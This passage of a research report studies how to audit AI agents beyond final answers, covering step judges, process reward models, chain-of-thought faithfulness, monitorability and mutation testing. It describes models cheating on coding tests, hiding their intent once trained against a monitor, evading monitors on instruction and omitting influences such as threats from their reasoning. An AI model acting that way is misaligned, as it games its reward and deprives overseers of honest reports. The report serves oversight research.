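| Imitated human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two versions got almost the same number of answers wrong, but the one trained only on answers had many more wrong steps behind its right answers. But the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough. By the same standards, the 11.4% would be 4.8% and 18.0%. The ranges overlap, but the imitating model did better by either standard.

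The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its judgements of individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, and with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to the right answer.

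In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI ran a much larger comparison. They collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They then used a process reward model to choose among many solutions generated by a model based on GPT-4. It picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of the test problems, beating both an outcome reward model and majority voting. On 234 newer exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

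The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained several smaller reward models on the same set of solutions with different kinds of labels. Models trained on step labels from the large process reward model did best, followed by those trained on its labels for whole solutions, then those trained on labels from an answer key. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two to solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, which the answer key marked as correct.

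These scores all count right answers, so they don't measure how many of the chosen solutions were sound. The training data also contained few silent faults, because Lightman and colleagues mostly gave their labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer.

### Harder problems have more hidden errors

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, measured how often right answers hide a faulty step at different levels of difficulty. They collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, and people with doctoral-level maths training marked the earliest error in each:

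| Problem set | Right-answer solutions | With a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 500 | 51.8% |

On the hardest set, slightly more than half of the solutions with right answers contained a faulty step. The true figures could be higher, because Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions on which too few annotators agreed, and annotators had more trouble agreeing on faulty solutions than on sound ones.

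This rise doesn't mean that an answer key misses a larger share of faulty solutions to hard problems. Suppose that a share a of all answers is right, a share s of those right answers hides a faulty step, and every wrong answer comes from a faulty solution. Then

miss rate = a·s / (a·s + 1 − a).

Zheng and colleagues deliberately collected equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With the share of right answers (a) at 50%, the miss rate is about 3% on GSM8K and 34% on Omni-MATH. But a model that got 90% of GSM8K and 25% of Omni-MATH right would have miss rates of 24% and 15%. A lower miss rate on Omni-MATH, the harder benchmark, would fit Jia and Mu's finding that planted errors reach the answer more often on harder tasks.

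The twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates may be well above those of current models. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, a language-model judge reviewed correct-answer solutions to olympiad and other competition problems. It approved the reasoning in 61.6% of those from the older Qwen2.5 models and 94.8% of those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Faulty steps may have become much rarer, but the approval rates are good evidence of this only if the judge can find such steps.

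### Judges that follow the answer

The metric under audit, CoT-Pass@k, was meant to separate sound reasoning from lucky guesses. The ordinary metric, Pass@k, measures whether at least one of k attempts reaches the right answer. CoT-Pass@k counts an attempt only if a judge also approves its chain of thought.

The audit gave the judges a mutation test. It took 720 right-answer solutions by two Qwen3.5 models, on problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four mutants of each. Two have a corrupted chain and the right answer, and two have a wrong answer. Each judge assessed every version three times, with the majority deciding. The shares that failed to win approval were:

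| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7% | 2% | 10% |
| One number changed mid-chain, right answer | 7% | 2% | 8% |
| Last quarter of the chain deleted, right answer | 15% | 8% | 13% |
| Wrong final answer, chain untouched | 82% | 66% | 29% |
| Same wrong answer throughout the chain | 75% | 46% | 38% |

Every mutant has a clean parent, so subtracting the first row gives paired discrimination. Paired discrimination is zero or slightly negative for all three judges on the changed number, and between 0.03 and 0.08 on the deleted quarter.

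V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected solutions mostly when the final answer was wrong. They were more lenient when the wrong value ran through the whole chain than when it appeared only in the final answer, even though the first case contains more errors. Their verdicts seem to have depended more on whether the chain agreed with the answer than on whether the mathematics was correct. R1-distill, the judge that the metric's creators chose, didn't show this pattern, but it approved 71% of the solutions in which only the final answer was wrong.

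CoT-Pass@k already requires a right answer, so the judge adds something only by catching faults like those in the second and third rows, which the judges missed.

The judges' failure to notice changed numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. The chains typically run to thousands of tokens, the later steps still use the original number, and nobody checked by hand whether each altered number mattered, so some chains may contain only a harmless slip in a side calculation. Missing a deleted quarter of the chain is a more serious failure because the deletion leaves a visible break, though in a long chain the missing part may only have rechecked the answer. The results therefore show that these judges overlook isolated slips, but provide less evidence about whether they would accept a thoroughly invalid argument.

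The audit also examined how the judges' verdicts affected CoT-Pass@k. With 64 attempts per problem, CoT-Pass@k was 19.7 points below Pass@k on average for the older models, but only 4.1 points below for the newer ones. The judges approved more of the newer models' solutions, and a problem still counts as solved if they approve even one of its solutions with the right answer.

Part of the remaining gap came from judges that ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. On some problem sets, this happened in 33% to 54% of the Gemma 4 judge's assessments of Qwen3.5 solutions. In thinking mode, counting the unfinished assessments as approvals would have removed 93% of the gap measured with this judge.

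The audit recommends that anyone who proposes such a metric publish the judge's results on planted errors. It also recommends reporting the metric beside plain Pass@k, under more than one token limit and with thinking both on and off.

### Stronger judges on the same kind of fault

The judges in that audit were all open models, and one had only 8 billion parameters. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested nine reasoning models, including some of the strongest from OpenAI and Anthropic. They planted flaws in maths solutions while keeping the answer valid, then had the models grade each solution from 0 to 3. Any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw.

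OpenAI's o1 detected 25.2% of the flaws, GPT-5 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, 83.4%. Each of the nine models gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions with both bad reasoning and a wrong answer. When they solved the problems themselves, each was right at least 94.7% of the time.

Sun and colleagues also gave school-level problems to 195 people, who detected 74.5% of the flaws, more than most of the models did, but also marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives people a score of about 0.58. Claude Fable 5 scored at least 0.74 on a set that included harder problems.

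The models were good at spotting circular arguments, but many struggled with solutions whose steps were out of order, and all did poorly when an essential step was missing. People were close to chance on missing steps too. Whether a missing step makes a solution corrupt depends on the standard. A mathematician might accept the solution and fill the gap, but the grading instructions explicitly treated a missing step as a flaw.

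GPT-6 Astra's failure on one problem is harder to defend. In the problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The planted solution justifies its answer of 20 trucks with a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and similar inventions. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60. The solution includes the fact that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, but no derivation of the 20.

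Sun and colleagues think the models are biased towards confirming answers they can identify as correct. To test this in four open models, they took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and replaced the model's internal representation of the answer with one from a copy of the solution in which the answer was one higher. The reasoning stayed the same, but the model now rejected the solution in 52% to 86% of cases. A correct answer can therefore cause a model to accept a solution with bad steps. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes produces this bias, but they did not test that.

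Models trained specifically to check steps had similar failures. The step judge at the refund desk succeeded, but it could compare each step with a written procedure. A maths judge has to assess whether each inference is valid without such a procedure.

### Training step checkers without step labels

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers often generate them automatically. A common method has a model continue many times from a given step and labels the step good if some continuations reach the right answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a step can be wrong even if a right answer is still reachable from it. At the refund desk, this method would give a perfect score to skipping the eligibility check on a full-price order, because the correct refund still follows. Because these labels come from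 outcomes, they miss the same errors that outcome-based checks miss.

Fan, Cong and colleagues propose a different method, TIPS. A model reads a solution, writes a critique, labels each step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only that prediction. If checking the steps carefully leads to better predictions, training should also reinforce careful checking.

They tested this on ProcessBench, where a checker must find the earliest error or declare the solution sound. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones:

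| Checker | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking before TIPS | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking after TIPS | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| 7B model trained on OpenAI's human step labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

A small model trained on 3,200 solutions without step labels outperformed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that step labels were still particularly important for ProcessBench, and that a checker trained on automatically generated labels scored very low.

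Scores around 80 also seem to conflict with the finding that judges miss most silent faults. One likely reason is that ProcessBench contains relatively few silent faults. Of its 2,221 faulty solutions, 1,700 (77%) end in a wrong answer, which any judge that can solve the problem can notice. The planted-error tests that keep the right answer don't give judges this clue.

Fan, Cong and colleagues also derive a condition for their method to work. Let Z be the critique, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and R the model's internal representation of the solution before it writes anything. Then

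I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information the critique adds about which steps are correct. On the right, the first term measures how uncertain the outcome is before the critique. The second term is the binary entropy of the error rate P_e, which is small when the model predicts outcomes accurately. The third measures how uncertain the outcome remains once the correctness of every step is known.

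In maths, the third term is usually small because the validity of the steps almost determines whether the answer is right. The term can be larger for agents, which may take only valid steps and still fail because they left something out, or break a rule and still succeed. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the validity of the steps is a poor predictor of the outcome, which is also when adding a step checker to an outcome check is most useful.

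The agent results fit this account. On tool-using tasks, TIPS raised the share of runs in which Qwen3-4B-Thinking correctly located the first error, or correctly found none, from 43.7% to 49.1%. Two other models gained 2.5 and 4.5 points. Even in maths, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's step checking improved only briefly and then deteriorated as the model became better at predicting outcomes, probably because it had learned a shortcut.

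### Step labels for tool-using agents

The agent tasks come from *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,000 runs by five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration that achieves little, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead.

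| Benchmark | Incorrect steps in successful runs | Incorrect steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several sources) | 14.0% | 64.6% |
| GAIA (web research) | 12.4% | 62.6% |
| BFCL (tool calls over several turns) | 3.8% | 31.9% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 8.0% | 48.0% |

These figures are shares of steps, not corrupt-pass shares. Successful τ²-bench runs averaged 12.6 steps, so an 8% share of incorrect steps is an average of about one per run. Those steps could be spread over most of the runs or concentrated in a few. Some concentration is likely, because the labelling rules mark every step that depends on an error as incorrect until the agent corrects it. The incorrect label also covers repeating a failed action without changing strategy, which this report counts as waste.

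Still, the table gives human-labelled evidence that agents take incorrect steps even in successful runs on all four benchmarks. Outcomes do provide information about the process, since incorrect steps were at least four times as common in failed runs.

Twenty language models then labeled the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking enabled, matched 81.6% of the original step labels but located the first error in only 65.8% of runs, a figure that again counts runs correctly judged error-free as successes. The two models examined in detail tended to label too many steps as correct, and neutral steps were the hardest for them to identify.

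Even imperfect step labels helped models choose between runs. Given eight attempts at each GAIA question, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked a successful one 56.6% of the time when it only predicted outcomes, and 64.2% of the time when it also used its own step labels. All five models that chose between runs did better when they used both.

### The case for grading outcomes

The simplest argument for grading outcomes is that it takes fewer resources. Uesato and colleagues put the final-answer label for a school maths problem at one to four tokens, compared with hundreds for a written solution. In the CoT-Pass@k audit, judging one solution with a correct final answer took 10,000 to 24,000 tokens. Anthropic's January 2026 guidance describes graders written in code as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, and warns that language-model graders are more expensive, vary from run to run and need calibration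 against human experts.

However, code can check both steps and outcomes. Anthropic's list of code-based graders includes checks on which tools an agent called and with what parameters. For example, a rule that requires an eligibility check before any refund costs little to run. Outcome grading is clearly cheaper only when nobody can write the required steps as rules.

A task can also have several valid paths. Like Anthropic, Google advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks, and its *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends looser, outcome-based checks. But its example of such a check is a language model that assesses whether the agent's chosen steps solved the problem successfully and safely, which is a step judge by the definitions used here. Both companies reject a fixed route, which is only one kind of process check.

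Outcome checks can also punish an unexpected solution. Anthropic describes a τ²-bench task about booking a flight in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. (The airline might disagree.)

The argument from variety is strongest where experts can measure how good a result is but can't specify how to reach a good one. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts, which developers can optimise for power consumption and area without knowing which design steps are good. If those measurements cover everything that matters, developers have little reason to grade the steps.

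Step labels are noisy, too. Lightman and colleagues accepted labellers who agreed with them on at least 75% of test questions. On AgentProcessBench, the two experts agreed on 89.1% of steps, but they had seen suggested labels from three language models. When new annotators relabelled 100 runs without those suggestions, they matched the original labels 84% of the time. A process score can therefore change by several points depending on who labelled the steps.

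Step labels are noisy, which is a good reason to report disagreement between graders, as Uesato and colleagues do. But much of the noise comes from asking broad questions, such as whether a step was reasonable. Asking whether an agent called the eligibility tool before the refund tool leaves much less to interpret. Grading only the outcome avoids disagreement about steps by accepting every step behind a right answer, which would have been wrong for about half of the right-answer solutions on Omni-MATH.

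The last argument is that outcome-based training has worked. According to Sun and colleagues, training for reasoning relies mainly on rewards for correct answers, and the resulting models can solve open problems in research mathematics. TIPS even produced a strong step checker through outcome-based training. Rewarding the written steps instead risks making the reasoning less revealing.

That record is strong evidence that rewarding outcomes improves outcomes, but weaker evidence about the steps. Uesato and colleagues took the model that had imitated human solutions and trained it further on right answers. Its wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while the share of right answers with a wrong step went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference small enough to be chance.

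They also expect maths to be a favourable case, because a bad step usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding right answers also discourages bad steps. In other tasks, a bad step can leave the reward unchanged or even raise it, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting more satisfaction. At the refund desk, an agent rewarded only for the final balance would get the same reward on a full-price order whether or not it checked eligibility, and skipping the check would save a call.

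## Whether written reasoning reveals how the answer was reached

A step judge can see what an agent wrote and which tools it called, but not the computation inside the model. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Since 2023, they have found many cases where it doesn't.

### Shaping the answer and disclosing what shaped it

Faithfulness covers two questions that need different experiments. The first is whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Experimenters test this by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, as Jia and Mu did when they altered a step and had the model continue. The second is whether the reasoning discloses what affected the answer. Experimenters test this by changing something in the prompt, such as a hint, and checking whether a model that changes its answer mentions the hint.

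Written reasoning can influence an answer without fully describing how the model reached it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a refund agent has to work out whether a customer qualifies. It writes that she bought the item 20 days ago, that the refund window is 30 days, and that a refund is due. If changing "20 days" to "70 days" would make it refuse, the text influences the decision. But the agent may also have been more willing to approve the refund because she threatened to post a bad review, which it never mentions. Conversely, a model might work out a sum internally and then write an accurate account of how it did so. Changing that account wouldn't change the answer.

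Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, also distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a monitor, usually another language model, can detect a particular behaviour from the material it reads. In one experiment, open models reasoned about security vulnerabilities. Analysis of the models' internal activity gave evidence of what they represented and used, but a monitor that had the reference answer still did no better than always guessing the most common label. In another, the prompt contained a hint from an authority. The monitor correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones, although seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

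Even a perfect step judge can detect only corruption that shows up in the agent's written reasoning or actions. It can detect a skipped eligibility check because the call is missing from the trajectory, whatever the agent writes. But giving in to a threat may leave no trace. Written reasoning that looks sound therefore doesn't prove that the process was sound, and the audits of passing runs described earlier would miss some corrupted passes even if their judges made no mistakes.

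### Biased prompts and shortened chains

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) added biases to multiple-choice prompts. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was A. In another, the user suggested an answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often switched to the answer the bias favoured and wrote a plausible justification that didn't mention the bias. Accuracy on 13 BIG-Bench Hard tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

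In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether written reasoning affects the answer by cutting Claude models' chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the text. If a model gives the same answer after half of its chain as after all of it, the second half probably didn't determine the answer. The results varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models depended less on their written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of reasoning models, reviews this work and related findings that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and chain structure.

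The two studies measure different failures. Turpin and colleagues found influences on the models' answers that were missing from the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that the written reasoning often had little effect on the answer. This is weaker evidence that the reasoning is misleading, because it can still accurately describe a calculation the model has already done.

### Hints and ordinary questions

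Newer models write much longer reasoning, which could reveal more about how they reached their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

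The unfaithfulness rates of 75% and 61% apply only when a planted hint has changed the answer, and the questions offered an easy shortcut, so they don't measure how often the models' ordinary reasoning is unfaithful. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues avoided planted hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time, though the two arguments could not both reflect a sound comparison.

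Such systematic contradictions occurred in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking enabled. The low rates are encouraging, but the method detects only influences that make a model contradict itself. A model that always picked the more famous of two rivers, for example, could answer both questions consistently without mentioning fame in its written reasoning.

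The hint study and the paired questions therefore give very different numbers for the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to mention a hint in about three-quarters of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer. In ordinary use, it contradicted itself in 0.04% of pairs, but contradiction is only one visible symptom of unfaithful reasoning. Neither figure measures the share of passing runs with hidden corruption.

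### Catching cheating, and training against the monitor

Written reasoning can be incomplete and still help a monitor, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied a reasoning model that sometimes cheated during training on coding tasks, for example by making a program quit before the tests could fail. A monitor running on GPT-4o, a weaker model, detected 60% of the cheating when it read only the actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning, in which the cheating model often stated its plan.

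They then reduced the model's reward whenever the monitor found cheating in its reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intent, and the monitor missed most cases. A developer who trains an agent against a step judge can therefore get better reports from the judge without changing the underlying process. A detection rate measured before that training no longer applies after it.

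Models can also leave out their reasons without any such pressure. Chen and colleagues trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing a hinted wrong answer. It learned to choose that answer on more than 99% of questions, but in most settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Cheating on a coding task usually takes planning, while choosing a hinted option takes none, which may explain why Baker and colleagues' monitor had much more to read.

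Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, concluded that monitoring reasoning is promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. They recommended using it alongside other safety methods and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI has since adopted the aim of not applying strong optimisation pressure directly to its models' reasoning. It has also committed to publishing monitorability results for its frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy.

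### How monitorable current models are

OpenAI bases those results on a set of tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In some tests, the researchers make a controlled change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether that change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor judges which steps the model took, for example whether it used a theorem that the problem requires. In a third group, the monitor judges a property of the output, such as whether the code contains a cheat.

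The score, called g-mean², is the share of true cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, as it would under paired discrimination. However, a monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, compared with 0 under paired discrimination, so a score of 0.25 isn't evidence that a monitor can detect true cases any better than chance.

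OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and monitors that read only actions and outputs did far worse than those that read the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an experiment in which how much the reasoning helped predict whether an answer was correct depended substantially on the strength of the model reading it and on whether that model could see the prompt.

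More recent results are less favourable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using monitors with three levels of access:

| Monitor reads | GPT-6 Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower at most output lengths |

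Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. GPT-6 Astra more often wrote little or nothing before acting, and in several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. The gap remained in two tests. In one, a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", a planted change shifted the model's answers, but the model justified them in its reasoning on apparently independent grounds. Turpin and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023. GPT-6 Astra cited the planted information in its final answers more often than its predecessor did, so an auditor could find information in the reply that was missing from the reasoning.

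The higher score from actions and outputs isn't clear evidence of greater openness. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but GPT-6 Astra hid them more conspicuously. Some apparent monitoring failures were errors in the tests. In a test of whether the model obtained consent, the user sometimes approved in a later message that the reasoning-only monitor couldn't see. Wording also caused difficulty on impossible coding tasks, where GPT-6 Astra often described a prohibited workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint.

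A check on written reasoning also requires the model to write its reasoning down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring, one of which is that reasoning must exist in text and be necessary for complex tasks. This condition holds less well for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, the AI Security Institute measured the length of competition maths problems that each model could solve half the time without writing any reasoning. The length rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, though the institute warned that the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

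The institute could generally understand GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than its predecessor's, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. Outside auditors may see even less of the reasoning. The institute received summaries of it, and up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A step judge with so little of the reasoning has to rely mainly on tool calls and their results.

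### When a task needs written reasoning

The best defence of reading a model's reasoning is that hint studies test the wrong situation. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything, so its written reasoning may just justify an answer it has already reached. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They argue that if a model has to write out a computation to complete it, a monitor can read that computation.

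METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested the idea by making the hints harder to use. When a model had to work through a complicated clue to get the answer, it almost always did so in its written reasoning. A hard question alone doesn't ensure this, because a simple hint can let the model skip the work. Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on the easier MMLU.

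Two other results support the same conclusion. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, on which cues that mainly affected the final response were harder to monitor than conditions that shaped the intermediate reasoning. GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required.

Jia and Mu found that planted errors reach the answer more often on hard tasks. This supports part of this argument, because it shows that the text affects the answer more when the task is difficult for the model. But they explicitly limit their claim to the text's effect on the answer and don't test whether the text reports the model's internal computation. A model can depend on every line it writes and still leave out something that influenced those lines.

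In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult classification tasks, such as choosing among ten thyroid diagnoses from 22 patient attributes. They counted reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without it. They then removed one attribute, such as the patient's sex, and generated up to 2,000 chains of thought in each condition to see how often the model still got the diagnosis right.

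Let p₁ be the rate of correct diagnoses with the attribute and p₀ the rate without it. The share of correct responses that the attribute must have influenced is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. R is then (0.50 − 0.40)/0.50, or 20%. This is a lower bound because sex may also have influenced some answers that the model would have got right without it. The bound holds only if including the patient's sex doesn't make it easier to reach the diagnosis by other routes.

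Let π be the share of correct responses in which the model uses the attribute in its written reasoning. The monitorability score is π/R, capped at 1. If R is 0.20 and the model uses the patient's sex in 2% of its correct responses, the score is 0.02/0.20, or 0.1. Repeating the patient's sex at the start doesn't count as using it, because models often copy out the whole record before they begin reasoning.

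For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct thyroid diagnoses that needed written reasoning, and an attribute about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model almost never used either in its text, so the scores for both attributes were close to zero. A second medical task produced clear failures for age and sex.

The model could hardly ever reach these answers without reasoning, so the reasoning that left out the attribute was not just a justification for an answer it had already chosen. The model might still have reasoned its way to a diagnosis and taken the attribute into account only at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took chains written without the attribute and inserted it just when the model had settled on an answer. That produced only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine attribute. Most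 of the attributes' influence therefore seems to have come through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention them.

This undermines the claim that necessary reasoning is always monitorable, but not the narrower claim about complicated clues. Bürger and colleagues distinguish an influence that slightly biases many steps, which never needs to be stated in its own sentence, from one that the model must work out over many consecutive steps. They expect the second kind to be visible if it takes enough steps, and they think the Google DeepMind experiments very likely tested such cases.

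The runs in the medical tests weren't necessarily corrupted, because the influences were legitimate evidence. A patient's sex can matter to a diagnosis. But the runs show that written reasoning can omit relevant influences, and there is no obvious reason it couldn't omit improper ones too. The largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for frontier models. However, GPT-6 Astra's results on the health questions suggest that the problem hasn't disappeared.

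Jia and Mu are more pessimistic. They argue that the text is uninformative on easy tasks because the model doesn't use it, and that on hard tasks an error spreads before a monitor can intervene. Both claims seem too strong for an audit. A model can write that it intends to cheat even on a task it could do without writing, and an auditor who reads a finished run doesn't need to stop the error before it spreads. The evidence better supports a limited use of written reasoning, because a step judge has a good chance of seeing the main calculation on a task that requires one but a poor chance of seeing a small bias that affected it.

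### Four combinations of text and computation

Reading a model's internal activity might eventually help when its written reasoning doesn't show how it reached an answer. Jia and Mu trained classifiers, known as probes, to predict from Gemma's internal activity whether it would ignore, repair or follow a planted error. One probe's accuracy was 99.9% with labels based largely on keywords but 75.0% with labels from a language model, mainly because the keyword labels had let it rely on the type of planted error. These probes need reliable labels before anyone can use them to audit agents.

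For now, testers have outcome checks, process checks and repeated runs in which they change the input. In the examples below, the refund agent has no eligibility tool, and the customer bought the item 20 days ago under a 30-day refund policy:

| Written reasoning | Computation | Example | What can detect the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Sound | The agent applies the 30-day rule and describes it correctly | There is no fault, so any flag is a false alarm |
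| Corrupted | Sound | It writes "70 days" but uses the correct figure and approves the refund | A step judge, but not an outcome check |
| Corrupted | Unsound | It approves the refund because the order is under €100, and writes this down | A step judge, or an outcome check on an order where this rule gives the wrong result |
| Clean | Unsound | It approves the refund because of a threat, but cites only the 30-day rule | Repeated runs with and without the threat, or an outcome check on an order where giving in is wrong |

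In the second case, the step judge correctly identifies an error in the text, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent based its decision on that error. Something similar happened when Phan and colleagues' models reached a wrong conclusion in their thinking and then gave the right answer.

In the last case, neither a step judge nor an outcome check can detect the fault from this run, because the written reasoning shows no sign of it and the refund is correct. Repeated runs can show that threats raise the approval rate on borderline orders. But as Bürger and colleagues point out, such experiments can't establish whether the influence affected any individual response. A tester could estimate how often threats lead to refunds but not identify the corrupted runs, and would have to suspect that threats matter before running the test.

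## From a mutation score to a miss rate on real runs

A mutation score measures a check against faults an experimenter chose. It equals the detection rate on real corrupted runs only if the planted faults are about as easy to detect as real ones and occur in the same proportions. Testers can correct the proportions with simple arithmetic once they know how often each type occurs in real runs. Showing that planted faults are as detectable as real ones is harder, and software engineers have studied that question since the 1990s.

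### How well mutants match real bugs

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, they compared test suites with and without a single test that exposed it. If adding that test also killed a mutant that the rest of the suite had missed, they counted the bug as coupled to the mutant. A developer trying to kill that mutant would have had a reason to write a similar test. They found that 73% of the bugs were coupled to at least one mutant.

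They then examined the other 95 bugs by hand. In 25 cases, a stronger version of an existing mutation operator would have worked, such as one that swaps two arguments of the same type. Seven bugs needed a new operator. They found no suitable operator for the remaining 63, usually because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm and no small edit to the correct program would reproduce the mistake.

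Test suites with higher mutation scores also tended to detect more real bugs, but larger suites do better on both measures because they contain more tests. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) tested how much of this link suite size could explain, using 231 Java bugs and 68 bugs in C programs. Most correlations between mutation score and bug detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 among suites of the same size.

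They also measured how closely each mutant behaved like the real bug, on a scale from 0 to 1. Half the bugs had at least one mutant that scored 0.9 or more, but only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5, so most mutants add noise to the mutation score. Still, for the bugs where the difference was statistically significant, the top tenth of suites by mutation score were more likely to detect the bug than random suites of the same size, by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C.

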